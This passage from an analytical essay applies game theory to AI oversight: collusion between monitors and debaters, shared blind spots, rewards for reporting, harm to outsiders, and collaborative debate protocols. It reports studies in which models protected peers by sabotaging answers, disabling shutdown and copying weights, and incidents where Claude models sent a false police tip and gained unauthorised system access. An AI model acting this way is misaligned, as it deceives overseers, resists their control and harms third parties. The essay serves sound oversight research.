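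Suppose an agent that does reason this way thinks the other will make the same choice with probability s. For the models that check each other's work, keeping quiet is worth 3s and reporting is worth s + 4(1 − s), so the agent prefers silence when s is above 2/3. If Alice and Bob announce their answers simultaneously, the agent prefers lying only when s is above about 99%. Nearly opposed payoffs therefore discourage collusion here too, but two copies of the same model with almost the same instructions might be similar enough to pass that threshold.

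### Is collusion avoidable?

In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), the researcher Eric Drexler argues that it is, provided that overseers choose the right conditions.

| Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when |
|---|---|
| Few systems have to take part | Many systems have to take part |
| The plot works even if some refuse | A single refusal defeats it |
| The systems have similar histories and goals | Their histories differ and some goals conflict |
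| Any system can talk to any other | Information passes through a few narrow channels |
| They meet repeatedly and see each other's actions | Each decision stands alone and they see little |
| They all know that these conditions hold | They know little about their situation |

Drexler suggests an organisation of many AI systems, in which some compete to propose plans and others compete to find problems with them. People choose a plan, specialised systems carry it out in small steps, and further systems monitor the work. Most of this makes sense even without worries about collusion, because competing proposals and independent critics also catch honest mistakes. Drexler needs only one workable arrangement to refute the claim that capable AIs will always collude.

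Diversity among AI systems can make collusion much harder to sustain, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a plot survives only if all 20 systems involved keep quiet, and each does so with probability 95%. If they decide independently, the plot survives with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If they are copies that always decide alike, it survives with probability 95%, the same as if only one system were involved.

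Adding systems also helps only if one dissenter is enough to defeat the collusion, as when a monitor can raise an alarm by itself rather than cast one vote out of three. Adding Carol made things worse for the human because a lone truth-teller then loses to two liars.

By these standards, an ordinary debate looks fairly vulnerable to collusion. It has only two players, often copies of one model. Each sees everything the other says, and they play each other many times in training. The debate is protected because their rewards are opposed and because one honest debater can be enough to expose a lie.

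Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think that AI systems capable enough to matter would probably collude. In *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine a few children who officially govern a city of sociopaths. The sociopaths start in rival factions, and the children use a chest of treasure to reward anyone who reveals a plot. Yudkowsky and Soares expect this arrangement to last only until the sociopaths can take the chest.

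This is a serious problem for rewards. Suppose a system gets 10 for reporting a plot, 1,000 for joining a plot that succeeds, and 0 for joining one that fails. It does better to join if it thinks the plot has more than a 1% chance of success. A heavy penalty for failure would raise that threshold, but the overseer can impose penalties and give rewards only while she is still in control.

Yudkowsky and Soares add that the temptation would be greatest when misaligned AIs were about to lose their last chance at power by helping people build an aligned superintelligence. They also doubt that anyone can find a monitor capable enough to detect another AI's deception but not capable enough to be dangerous. They think complicated arrangements of AIs mostly make the point of failure harder to see.

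Much of this dispute is about what capable AI systems will be like. The sociopaths have lasting goals and can always use more treasure. Two such agents can benefit from a deal even if their goals differ, as long as those goals aren't exactly opposed and they can trust each other to keep the deal. Drexler argues that highly capable AI doesn't have to be a single entity with goals of its own. A system that only answers the question it is given may have no use for a share of the world, and so nothing to gain from a plot.

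Agents with lasting goals might make deals with people instead of each other. Their choice depends partly on whose promises they can check. If AI systems can inspect one another's code but can't tell whether a government will keep its word, other AIs are more attractive partners.

Drexler's conditions seem to make collusion harder, but he doesn't say how much diversity or isolation is enough, and developers have a strong reason to give up some of both. Training a leading model costs far more than copying it, so a company will often prefer many copies of its best model to twenty different ones. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is strongest for systems that could overpower the people in charge. For systems that can't, a reward for reporting a plot may still be worth more than joining one that will probably fail.

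### Shared mistakes and models that protect each other

Two systems with no shared interest can still fail to expose each other's errors because they make the same mistakes. Opposed rewards don't help, because even a critic rewarded for exposing every flaw in the other side's answer can't report the ones it fails to detect.

Suppose each of two monitors misses 10% of flaws. If their misses are independent, only 1% of flaws get past both. If the second monitor misses half of the flaws that the first one misses, 5% get past both, which is five times what an overseer who assumed independence would expect.

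Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that AI judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. The correlation between similarity and score averaged 0.84. Real differences in accuracy explained part of this, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after they controlled for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, the Llama model did better, scoring 51% against the smaller Qwen model's 41%.

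Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same pattern, and also that models with the same developer or underlying architecture make more similar errors. Both papers tested models that have since been surpassed. If the trend has continued, AI critics will share more blind spots with the systems they check just when people most need the critics' help.

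Models may also avoid harming each other. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026) tested eight models, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. All of them sometimes acted to protect another model without being asked. They put deliberate errors in their answers, disabled shutdown mechanisms, pretended to comply and tried to copy the other model's weights elsewhere. Rates of these behaviours reached 99% in some cases. The models protected cooperative peers more, but also protected peers they recognised as uncooperative. They also protected themselves more strongly when a peer was present.

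The researchers aren't sure why. According to Fortune (2026), they suggest that the models may be imitating patterns in human data, or may have "a general aversion to causing perceived harm to other agents". Either explanation is a problem for an overseer. Suppose a monitor gets a reward of 1 for a correct report, but the report leads to the other model's shutdown, which the monitor counts as a loss of w. It reports only if w is below 1, so a large enough w keeps it quiet even if the reward rule is exactly zero-sum.

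This differs from collusion through threats or promises because the monitor doesn't need to expect anything in return. It could happen between two models that interact only once. The experiments don't show how often models protect each other in ordinary use, but they are direct evidence against assuming that only the designer's rewards drive models' behavior.

### Making collusion harder

An overseer can run each check in a separate session, so that the systems have no memory of one another. This removes the threats and rewards that sustain collusion in repeated play. It might also weaken peer-preservation, since the models in that study had information about their past interactions with the peer. Regulators use a similar idea in human markets. Idowu and colleagues explain that sealed bids make cartels less stable, because a member can undercut the agreed price before the others notice. They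 also describe how the European Commission got shipping companies to stop announcing planned prices, a practice that had helped the companies coordinate.

However, separate sessions don't erase what a model has learned in training. If training has made a model reluctant to report other models, it will be reluctant in every new session. Separate sessions also don't stop copies from reasoning alike, and they don't work at all if the systems find a way to leave messages for each other.

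Using models from different developers addresses some of these problems, because such models probably have fewer errors in common and less reason to expect each other to make the same choices. But they are also more likely than two copies of one model to have learned different proxies for their reward, or to disagree about what a confused judge will do. Either difference can give them a shared interest.

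Whether to use copies of one model or different models depends on the task. If a monitor's main task is to catch errors, a model with different blind spots is probably more useful. The case for copies is stronger in a debate that relies on the two sides having opposing goals. Nobody seems to have measured this trade-off. UK AISI lists defining "independent" as an open problem for safety methods that rely on independent models. Two systems that cannot communicate may still make the same mistakes, and even if their mistakes differ, they may share the goal of avoiding shutdown.

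Competition authorities often break up cartels by rewarding the first member to confess. Idowu and colleagues cite the truck manufacturer MAN, which revealed a European cartel and avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion. For AI systems, they suggest immunity or a reward for the first agent to report collusion, with smaller benefits for those that report later.

Suppose the overseer offers a one-off reward of b to whichever of the two mutually checking models reports first. Silence is still worth 3/(1 − d), while reporting is now worth 4 + b + d/(1 − d). Silence remains an equilibrium when

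d ≥ (1 + b)/(3 + b).

A reward of 5 raises this threshold from 1/3 to 3/4, and a reward of 17 raises it to 9/10. If the arrangement has a 99% chance of continuing each day, the reward must be more than 197, because it has to outweigh an extra 2 a day for about a hundred days. Rotating the models often takes little effort and lowers d, so a smaller reward is enough.

Large rewards for reporting create a new opportunity for collusion. If the reward for a report exceeds the penalty to the reported model, the pair can stage minor plots and take turns reporting them. The overseer can prevent this by making the penalty at least as large as the reward. If the two are equal, that part of the game is zero-sum between the two models, and the pair gains nothing by staging a plot.

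Penalties are harder to apply to AI agents than to companies. Idowu and colleagues point out that a developer can slightly modify a penalised agent and deploy it under a new name. It may also be impossible to tell which agent started the collusion, or whether the agents were colluding or cooperating usefully. Penalties are easier to apply in training, where a penalty is just a number. In one simulation that Idowu and colleagues describe, collusion between pricing programs fell almost to zero as the penalty grew. But that penalty applied whenever a program's price was above the market average, which is easy to measure. If the overseer can penalise only the collusion she notices, training may teach the models to hide it better.

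## Harm to the judge and to people outside the game

Preventing collusion stops two debaters from benefiting together in ways that harm someone else, but either of them can still do harm alone while following the rules and trying to win.

### The third column

Suppose Alice argues that a bridge is unsafe and Bob argues that it is safe. Alice can make either of two arguments, each of which would win 60% of the time. One relies only on measurements of the cracks. The other adds hints that the maintenance firm was negligent. The firm did nothing wrong, but the hints would cost it 5 in lost contracts, on a scale where winning the debate is worth 1.

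| Alice's argument | Alice | Bob | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurements only | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Measurements and hints | 0.6 | 0.4 | −5 |

The debaters' payoffs add up to 1 in both rows, but this puts no limit on the values in the third column. Replacing the −5 with −5,000 would leave the game's value and equilibria unchanged, because both depend only on the first two columns.

Alice is indifferent between the two arguments, so the theory doesn't predict which one she uses. If the hints raised her chance of winning by 0.1 percentage points, to 60.1%, she would prefer them, even though the firm would lose 5. Bob has a reason to defend the firm only when doing so helps him win.

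The debaters' payoffs add up to the same total in every outcome. So if we add up everyone's payoffs, one debate can be better than another only because of the payoffs in the third column, which the game leaves out.

That column also includes the judge's payoff. Here the judge may correctly conclude that the bridge is unsafe, but also form a false belief about the firm and refuse to hire it for the next job. A researcher who measures only the accuracy of verdicts would count this debate as a success.

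### Choosing among winning arguments

The bridge comes from Holland and colleagues, whose debater selects evidence that points towards neglected maintenance while arguing that the bridge is unsafe. They write this debater's combined objective as

U = Φ + λΨ

where Φ is success at the task (here, winning), Ψ measures how well the debate serves a latent aim, and λ is the weight the debater gives to that aim. Since many arguments may be equally likely to win, even a tiny positive λ can decide which one the debater uses. If λ is 0.01 and the latent aim is worth 1, the debater will give up as much as one percentage point of its chance of winning.

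Rewarding wins does little to remove such an aim, because a debater that pursues it only when choosing between options equally likely to win will win just as often as one that doesn't pursue it.

Holland and colleagues work out the trade-off between winning and pursuing a latent aim in the doubly-efficient debate protocol, in which one debater makes a long series of reports and the other can challenge any of them. The latent aim is to reveal something to the judge that is unrelated to the question. Small departures from honest reporting look like ordinary estimation error, and the debater's chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the right figure. Larger departures serve the latent aim better, but they make a challenge likely to succeed. The debater can therefore pursue its latent aim up to a certain point with almost no change in its chance of winning, and the effect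 of the small departures accumulates as the debate gets longer.

In this model the disclosure accumulates slowly. By the paper's formulas, the largest departure that provably carries almost no penalty is 1/2,400 on a probability scale from 0 to 1, even for the computations least sensitive to error. The guaranteed disclosure grows with the square of that number, so, ignoring constants, it becomes substantial only after about six million steps. Ordinary arguments probably leave much more room for such departures, since a debater can also choose which true points to make, in what order and with what emphasis. But that is a guess, because the result is a theorem about a mathematical protocol, not a measurement of language models.

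Holland and colleagues point out that rewarding accurate reports may not be enough, because the gain from the latent aim can outweigh the reward. They instead let the opponent challenge a persistent lean across many rounds, even if no single report is bad enough to challenge. Under this rule, a debater with a large enough lean wins at most one time in 150 against an honest opponent, while an honest debater with a true claim still wins at least three times in five.

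A window of 256 rounds is long enough to catch a persistent lean of 1/2,400. Catching a lean half that size takes a window four times as long, and the judge has to do the extra checking. The guarantee also covers only the strategy studied, and no claim is made that it keeps other information out of the debate.

The remedy depends on the debaters having opposed rewards. Bob may not care what Alice is trying to reveal, but he wins if he can show that her reports are biased. In the bridge example, he can't win this way because the hints break no rule.

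### What the contest itself costs

Arguing also uses up resources. Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, surveys models in which players spend effort to win a prize, such as a lawsuit or a public contract. In the version named after the economist Gordon Tullock, two players spend x and y, and the first wins with probability x/(x + y). If the prize is worth 1, the first player's expected payoff is

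x/(x + y) − x.

Extra effort raises a player's chance of winning at a rate of y/(x + y)² and lowers their payoff by 1 per unit. The player stops adding effort when the two rates are equal. The same is true for the other player, so x = y = 1/4. Each wins half the time and keeps 1/4 on average after subtracting their effort, so the contest consumes half the prize. If both had put in only 0.01, each would still have won half the time and would have kept 0.49 on average.

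The waste grows with the size of the prize and the number of players. With ten players, their combined effort is worth nine-tenths of the prize. The waste shrinks if effort has less influence on the result. For example, if the chance of winning depends on the square roots of x and y, two players each put in effort worth only one-eighth of the prize. A judge who is less swayed by effort therefore reduces the waste as well as making fewer mistakes.

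Applied to persuasion, Tullock's model implies that verdicts would be just as accurate if both debaters spent half as much time polishing their arguments, because only the ratio of their efforts matters. But debaters can also put effort into finding a real flaw, which gives the judge information. Corchón makes a similar distinction between fights over monopoly rights, which a planner would stop, and contests in research and development, which the planner might subsidise. A limit on the length of a debate reduces both kinds of effort, and in Kovařík and Carey's model one turn too few can make the answer as wrong as possible.

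AI debaters usually aren't penalized for the effort they use. The developer pays for the computing and the judge spends time reading, so both burdens belong in the third column, and a debater that gains from writing more will write up to whatever limit applies. The designer could reduce each debater's reward according to its effort, as a length penalty does. But then the rewards would no longer add up to a constant, and both debaters would gain if neither looked very hard for flaws.

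### Paying the opponent for the harm

A designer can make the third column matter without giving up the zero sum by charging the speaker for any harm and paying the charge to the opponent. Let w be Alice's chance of winning, and let a and b be the harm that Alice and Bob cause. Alice then gets w − a + b and Bob gets 1 − w + a − b, which always add up to 1. For the bridge, the payoffs become:

| Alice's argument | Alice | Bob | Everyone else |
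|---|---|---|---|
| Measurements only | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Measurements and hints | −4.4 | 5.4 | −5 |

Alice now leaves out the hints. If she does use them, Bob has a strong reason to point out the harm. An ordinary fine wouldn't give him that reason, and it would leave room for a deal. His silence would save Alice 5 and he would lose nothing, so both could gain if she offered him something in return. When the charge goes to Bob, he loses exactly what she saves if he stays silent, so no such deal can benefit both.

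The same transfer can replace a length penalty. Suppose effort doesn't otherwise reduce a debater's payoff, and the designer subtracts each debater's effort from its own payoff and adds it to the other's. Alice then gets x/(x + y) − x + y. She again puts in an effort of 1/4, and so does Bob. The two transfers cancel out, and each gets 1/2 on average. A truce would give them the same, so they have no shared interest in one. If the designer triples the transfer, each puts in only 1/12.

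The payment doesn't help the maintenance firm, which still loses 5 if Alice uses the hints. In training, the charge is only a number added to Bob's reward, so the scheme can deter harm but can't compensate anyone for it.

Alice will still cause harm if she gains more from it than the penalty takes away. Her gain includes any progress toward a latent aim, so Holland and colleagues' doubt about rewarding accuracy applies here too.

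### Unseen harm, shared harm and false accusations

A charge works only if someone notices the harm. Suppose the hints raise Alice's chance of winning by 0.1. With a charge of 5, she leaves them out if the chance of someone noticing the harm is above 2%. But if the harm to the firm is only 0.2 and the charge equals the harm, that chance has to be above 50% to deter her. The designer could raise the charge to make up for unnoticed cases, but would need to know how common they are. Raising the charge can't deter harms that nobody ever notices, and training could even favour them over visible ones. Many harms also appear only after the debate is over, as when the firm loses a contract months later.

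The charges still give each debater a reason to avoid causing harm when both cause it. If each does separate damage of 5, the charges cancel out, but each would still have been better off by 5 if it had caused no damage. Charges on effort also cancel out and still reduce effort.

The scheme fails if nobody can tell who caused the harm. Splitting a charge of 5 equally makes each debater lose 2.5 and gain 2.5, so neither has any reason to be careful. No other zero-sum rule can leave both debaters worse off after a harmful debate than after a harmless one, because their total payoff would have to fall. A rule that penalizes both can, but it gives them a shared interest in hiding the harm.

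When a harm requires contributions from both debaters, the designer could penalize whichever one supplies the last piece. Suppose two facts together identify an anonymous patient. Bob could then gain 5 by revealing the first and provoking Alice into revealing the second.

Alice's opponent can also exploit her caution. Suppose he falsely denies something that she can prove only by publishing a private medical record. The proof would raise her chance of winning from 50% to 90%, a gain of 0.4, but she would incur a penalty of 5. She therefore lets the denial stand, and the judge may reach the wrong verdict. Letting her show the record only to the judge would reduce the harm and the penalty, but the judge would have to keep it private.

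The payment also rewards false accusations. If the judge upholds one in ten of them, each is worth 0.5 to Bob on average, as much as raising his chance of winning the debate from 50% to 100%. The designer can discourage this by making Bob pay Alice an amount z when an accusation fails, which keeps the game zero-sum. A false accusation then yields 5 × 0.1 − 0.9z on average, which is negative when z is above about 0.56. If the judge upholds 60% of true accusations, those remain worthwhile as long as z is below 7.5. Any z between these limits works, but the range exists only because the judge can tell true accusations from false ones. If the judge upheld both equally often, any z that stopped the false ones would stop the true ones too.

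Even a judge who is good at this may end up hearing little besides disputes over charges. A dispute over a charge of 5 is a contest for a prize of 5, so in Tullock's model each side would spend 1.25 on it, more than the original debate was worth.

### When outsiders bear the cost of a test

Safety tests can harm people outside them too. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which its Claude models took unintended actions on real websites, such as submitting sensitive forms and working around restrictions on access to data. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and notified the agencies.

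In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent example tasks for randomly chosen webpages and carry them out. It sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) reports that the site's records marked the tip as spam and that it never reached investigators. The police learned of it nearly twelve weeks later, when Anthropic told them. They replied that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families".

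This wasn't a zero-sum game, since Claude had no opponent. But the police were in the same position as the maintenance firm, because a test of whether a model can complete a task doesn't measure how the attempt harms other people. A transfer wouldn't have helped, because there was no opponent to collect it and nobody knew about the harm at the time.

Other incidents were more serious. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The tests were supposed to be offline simulations, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four cases, which dated from January and which Anthropic found at least six months later. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no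 others as severe. So harm can go unnoticed for months even when the developer has a full record of what the model did.

In a separate test, UK AISI deliberately turned on internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs.

Both organisations responded by restricting access. UK AISI no longer enables internet access by default in its cyber tests, and *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has cut live web access for its internal evaluations. Restricting access can prevent even harm that nobody would have noticed, as long as the isolation holds. It didn't hold for the agents that METR investigated. Restricting access also makes a test less like real use, so a model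 may recognise the test more easily.

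## Oversight games that reward agents for a shared result

Penalizing debaters for harm or cutting off their internet access still leaves them as opponents. Some researchers would prefer to give the AI systems a goal that the overseer shares, such as finding the right answer. The players' payoffs then rise and fall together, so the minimax theorem's guarantee no longer applies and the designer needs a different one.

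### The case against competition

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) argue in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* that debaters who care only about winning can settle into sending messages that give the judge no information. In their model, a question has two possible answers and each debater defends one. The judge reads both debaters' opening answers and then the debate. Each debater's payoff is its chance of winning.

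Economists call a message "cheap talk" when sending it carries no penalty and the receiver can't check it. Cheap talk usually allows a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the messages are the same whatever the truth is. Debate has such an equilibrium in this model because a debater's payoff depends on how the judge reacts to its words, not on whether they are true. If calling an answer "fundamentally flawed" sways the judge, it does so whether or not there is a flaw. Both debaters can therefore use their most persuasive lines every time, and a judge who understands this learns nothing from them. She can still ignore the debate, so she does no worse than she would without it.

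Rewarding agreement causes a different problem. Suppose one model notices a made-up quotation in an answer and the other misses it. If they are rewarded for reaching a consensus, the first model gains by dropping the point. Chen and colleagues prove that throwing away disagreements this way can never help a judge who reasons perfectly. It hurts her whenever the lost points would have changed her verdict.

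### Collaborative debate

The alternative, ColMAD, first asks two models for independent answers and skips the debate if they agree. If they disagree, each still defends its own side but is instructed to seek the truth and adopt the other side's valid points. Each must also quote evidence, admit one possible weakness in its argument and state its confidence. Software checks the quotations against the source, and a judge decides.

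Chen and colleagues used this to look for mistakes in 420 responses by an early version of GPT-4. The responses came from three tasks: writing maths problems to a specification, checking claims against evidence, and deciding whether a question has an answer. The score, called F2, runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of errors that the judge catches with the share of flagged responses that contain an error. It gives more weight to the share of errors caught. The first model in each pair also served as the judge.

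| Debaters | Better model alone | Competitive | Consensus | Collaborative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 | 82.2 | 56.4 | 85.0 | 86.3 |
| Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o-mini | 82.2 | 80.2 | 85.5 | 86.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini and Mistral Small | 82.2 | 34.0 | 75.0 | 79.2 |
| Llama 3.1 and Mistral Small | 81.7 | 63.6 | 78.6 | 82.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1 | 82.2 | 24.9 | 79.2 | 82.1 |
| Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1 | 81.7 | 57.0 | 81.6 | 84.7 |

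Collaboration scores higher than competition for every pair, often by a large margin. But F2 gives high scores to a judge that flags almost everything. About 62% of the responses contained an error, so a program that flagged all of them without reading any would score about 89, higher than every entry in the table.

On the maths task with GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1, the published scores imply that the collaborative judge flagged 135 of the 140 responses. That included all 87 with real errors, but also 48 of the 53 sound ones. The competitive judge flagged 84 responses, 56 of which contained real errors. The collaborative judge was therefore right about 92 responses and the competitive judge about 81, a much smaller gap than the F2 scores suggest. A judge that flagged every response would have been right about 87.

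The competitive version was also handicapped because it held a debate about every response, so one debater had to defend the response even if both models had already found a mistake in it. Skipping those debates raised the competitive scores, though they stayed below the collaborative ones. A separate check of the claims in disputed cases provides better evidence for collaboration. An independent rater found that the collaborative debates had the largest share of supported claims and the competitive debates had the largest share of contradicted claims.

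The benefit also seems to depend on using different models. When both debaters were copies of GPT-4o-mini, every kind of debate did worse than a single model.

### Comparing the worst case with the best case

The theory behind ColMAD ranks the protocols by how often the judge errs. The comparison is uneven because it evaluates competitive debate at the equilibrium that is worst for the judge and collaborative debate at the one that is best.

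In the collaborative game, a debater's reward is the information its message carries about the true answer. Information here measures how closely the message and the answer are correlated. A debater that always names the wrong answer therefore earns the same full reward as one that always names the right answer, because anyone who knew its habit could reverse what it said.

Suppose a judge starts at even odds and faces two debaters who know the answer. If she believes them, she is always right when they are honest and always wrong when they have settled on the reversed code. If she reverses what they say, she is right only when they use the reversed code. Both codes are equilibria, so the best accuracy she can guarantee before knowing which one she faces is 50%, which she gets by ignoring the debaters. Her worst case in competitive debate is also 50%, so collaboration guarantees no more than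 competition when both protocols have to meet the same standard.

Comparing the best equilibria would favour collaboration over debate because of the minimax theorem. Suppose the opening answers and the way the judge reacts to messages are fixed. If both debaters know the truth, they play one zero-sum game when the answer is yes and another when it is no. With cheap talk, the two games have the same payoff matrix and therefore the same value. The judge then says "yes" equally often in both cases, in every equilibrium, so the verdict gives no information about the truth.

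That conclusion is too strong to describe real debates because it assumes that nobody can check anything. Suppose one debater says there is an error in a maths problem that was supposed to use only whole numbers. The debater can quote the line with 2.5 in it, and the judge can look. If she reports an error only when someone shows her such a line, that debater can win if and only if the line exists. The payoff matrix now depends on the truth, and opposed interests become useful again, as they are in Milgrom and Roberts's model of evidence that nobody can fake.

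Chen and colleagues accept that competitive debate informed judges in earlier experiments, and they attribute this to the debaters reaching a better equilibrium. It seems more likely that debate worked because the arguments were partly checkable. Their own protocol includes software that checks quotations, but the cheap-talk model leaves this check out.

### Who can pay for information?

A more practical difficulty is that the designer needs the true answer to calculate how much information a message carries about it. Debate is meant for questions whose answers she doesn't have, so she can't calculate the reward for them. If she had the answers, she could train a model on them directly and wouldn't need a debate.

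She could instead reward the debaters for changes in the judge's confidence. Moving a judge from 50% to 90% confidence would then count as about 0.53 bits of information, whether or not the judge moved towards the truth. Both debaters would want a confident judge, and neither would gain by making the judge doubt a mistaken belief. A joint penalty for confusing debates similarly gives both a reason to keep quiet about flaws. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) shows that even a shared score for correct verdicts can teach agents to approve each other's work without checking it, because the work is usually right.

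So a modest guarantee replaces minimax here. Debate can't hurt a judge who reasons perfectly, and it helps her if the messages are informative, which requires that the debaters want to inform her and that she know how to interpret what they say.

### Resolving disagreements before the judge decides

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) borrows from human mediation. Two AI consultants first answer a multiple-choice question independently. If they disagree, each reads the other's reasoning, looks for the crux (the premise or step their disagreement depends on), and then either keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They continue until they agree, for at most five turns, and then a weaker judge reads the exchange and answers the question. In the debate baseline, each consultant must defend its original answer for all five turns.

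The tests used 620 questions from three sets of expert-level problems: GPQA, SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. On each question, exactly one of the two consultants had started with the right answer. The consultant pairs were GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and the very small Gemma-3-4B.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
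| Debate | 49.2% |
| Independent advice from both consultants | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| More accurate consultant alone | 64.6% |

Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of 12 combinations of question set, consultants and judge. But debate is a weak standard here, because judges did better with two separate pieces of advice than with debate. On average, an overseer who ignored the procedure and trusted the better consultant would have done even better.

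But she might not know which consultant is better. Jiang and colleagues also ran a balanced version in which each consultant started out right about half the time, so trusting either one would give about 50% accuracy. Disagreement resolution averaged about 59% across the 12 combinations, and debate averaged about 42%. The consultants seem to move towards the truth when they discuss their reasons.

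The judge has little effect on the result of disagreement resolution, so a better judge adds little. The consultants nearly always reached agreement, and GPT-4o-mini, as judge, accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases. When they agreed on a wrong answer, it almost never caught the mistake. With GPT-4o and Claude as consultants, disagreement resolution did 6.3 percentage points better than debate for the weakest judges, but about 3 points worse for stronger ones, which could apparently benefit from hearing the consultants argue.

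The paper offers a theorem in place of minimax, and it depends on the consultants being well calibrated. Take the average squared gap between a consultant's stated confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If β is the larger of the two consultants' averages, both finish with the right answer with probability at least

1 − 8β.

This bound is above one half only if β is below 1/16, or about 0.06. The reported figures imply averages of roughly 0.24 to 0.27 for the four consultants. A consultant that always claimed to be 50% sure would get 0.25. So the bound is negative for the models in the experiment and rules out nothing.

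Jiang and colleagues also assume that consultants "generally adhere to the instructions" and reason reliably. They argue that a dishonest model would cause about as much trouble in debate, but that seems doubtful. In their experiment, GPT-4o switched to the other consultant's answer in 86% of its moves, so a dishonest partner could often have created a false consensus just by refusing to switch, and the judge would have accepted it. In a debate, the honest side can't give in, and a designer who trains the debaters can reward it for exposing the lie.

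### Instructions and rewards

In both sets of experiments, the models received instructions but no rewards. A "competitive" debater was a model told to win. The experiments therefore compare two ways of prompting a model, and neither group trained models on the rewards in its theory.

Training can easily reverse what a prompt asks for, as it did for the "honest broker" critic in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. The researchers also told the solver to give wrong answers. At first it obeyed, sometimes revealing the instruction with remarks like "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". By the end of training it was ignoring the instruction and its accuracy reached about the usual peak, presumably because correct solutions convince the judge more easily. However, a critic told to mislead a weakened judge kept inventing errors throughout training, which still earned it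 reward.

Competitors that bluff and exaggerate when prompted might not do so after training, since bluffing may be a losing strategy against an opponent that profits from exposing it. Collaborators that behave well when prompted might also behave worse after training on a shared reward. The closest evidence on this is discouraging. In Anil and colleagues' image experiment, a verifier that had trained with a fully cooperative prover later accepted every false claim.

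*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* comes a little closer to training, because it studies whether a weak judge produces better reward labels after a debate than after hearing a single adviser. But it still doesn't train the debaters. Prompted experiments are the right kind of evidence for someone who wants to use existing models as they are, but they mostly suggest hypotheses for someone choosing a reward.

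### Potential games

A shared reward is easier to pay when it depends on things the designer can observe, such as whether an agent broke a safety rule and how often it interrupted someone. Games with such rewards can have a guarantee of their own if they are potential games. In a potential game, a single function Φ, the potential, tracks what every player gains by changing strategy alone:

change in the player's payoff = change in Φ.

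The two agents choosing between file formats play a potential game, with their common payoff as Φ. If players take turns improving their own payoffs, each improvement raises Φ, so in a finite game they must eventually stop at a Nash equilibrium. That equilibrium may be a poor one, such as both agents using the old format.

Matching pennies has no potential. If both coins start on heads, Odd gains 2 by switching to tails, then Even gains 2 by switching to tails, then Odd gains 2 by switching back, and Even gains 2 by switching back. The coins are then where they started, but Φ would have had to rise by 8.

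In fact a two-player zero-sum game can be a potential game only in a trivial case. In a potential game, each player's payoff is Φ plus a term that depends only on the other player's strategy. For payoffs A and −A this means

A(x, y) = Φ(x, y) + f(y) and −A(x, y) = Φ(x, y) + g(x).

Subtracting gives 2A(x, y) = f(y) − g(x), so neither player's best choice depends on what the other does. A designer who wants a zero-sum game to have the guarantees of a potential game therefore has to give up almost all strategic interaction between the players.

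### When should an agent ask for help?

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) applies this idea to an AI agent and a human overseer. At each step, an existing model, used without retraining, proposes an action. A control layer added to the model decides whether to act or ask, while the human simultaneously decides whether to trust or oversee.

| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
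| Agent acts | Proposed action goes ahead | Proposed action goes ahead |
| Agent asks | Proposed action goes ahead | Human can replace the action or shut the system down |

Under their main theorem, if an agent switches from asking to acting in one situation and is no worse off, the human is no worse off either. An agent that seeks more independence for its own benefit would therefore never gain it at the human's expense.

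The theorem assumes that the game is a potential game that unfolds over many steps and that it satisfies an "ask-burden" condition. The human's payoff is Φ plus a term that depends only on the agent's strategy, and the condition requires that this term not fall when the agent stops asking. The agent's gain from this change equals the change in Φ, so Φ doesn't fall if the agent is no worse off. The human's gain is the change in Φ plus the change in the extra term, so the human is no worse off either.

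But the condition assumes most of what the theorem concludes. The change in the extra term is the human's gain minus the agent's gain, so if it must be non-negative, the human must always gain at least as much from the agent's independence as the agent does. Suppose an agent gains 2 by skipping a confirmation and exposes its user to an expected loss of 5. The condition excludes this case, though it is the kind an overseer worries about.

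Designers can meet both assumptions by giving the two players the same reward. Overman and Bayati subtract a large penalty for each unsafe action and small penalties for asking and overseeing. The theorem is then obviously true because the two payoffs are equal. This reward is practical because a designer can calculate it from a list of forbidden actions without knowing the model's original goal.

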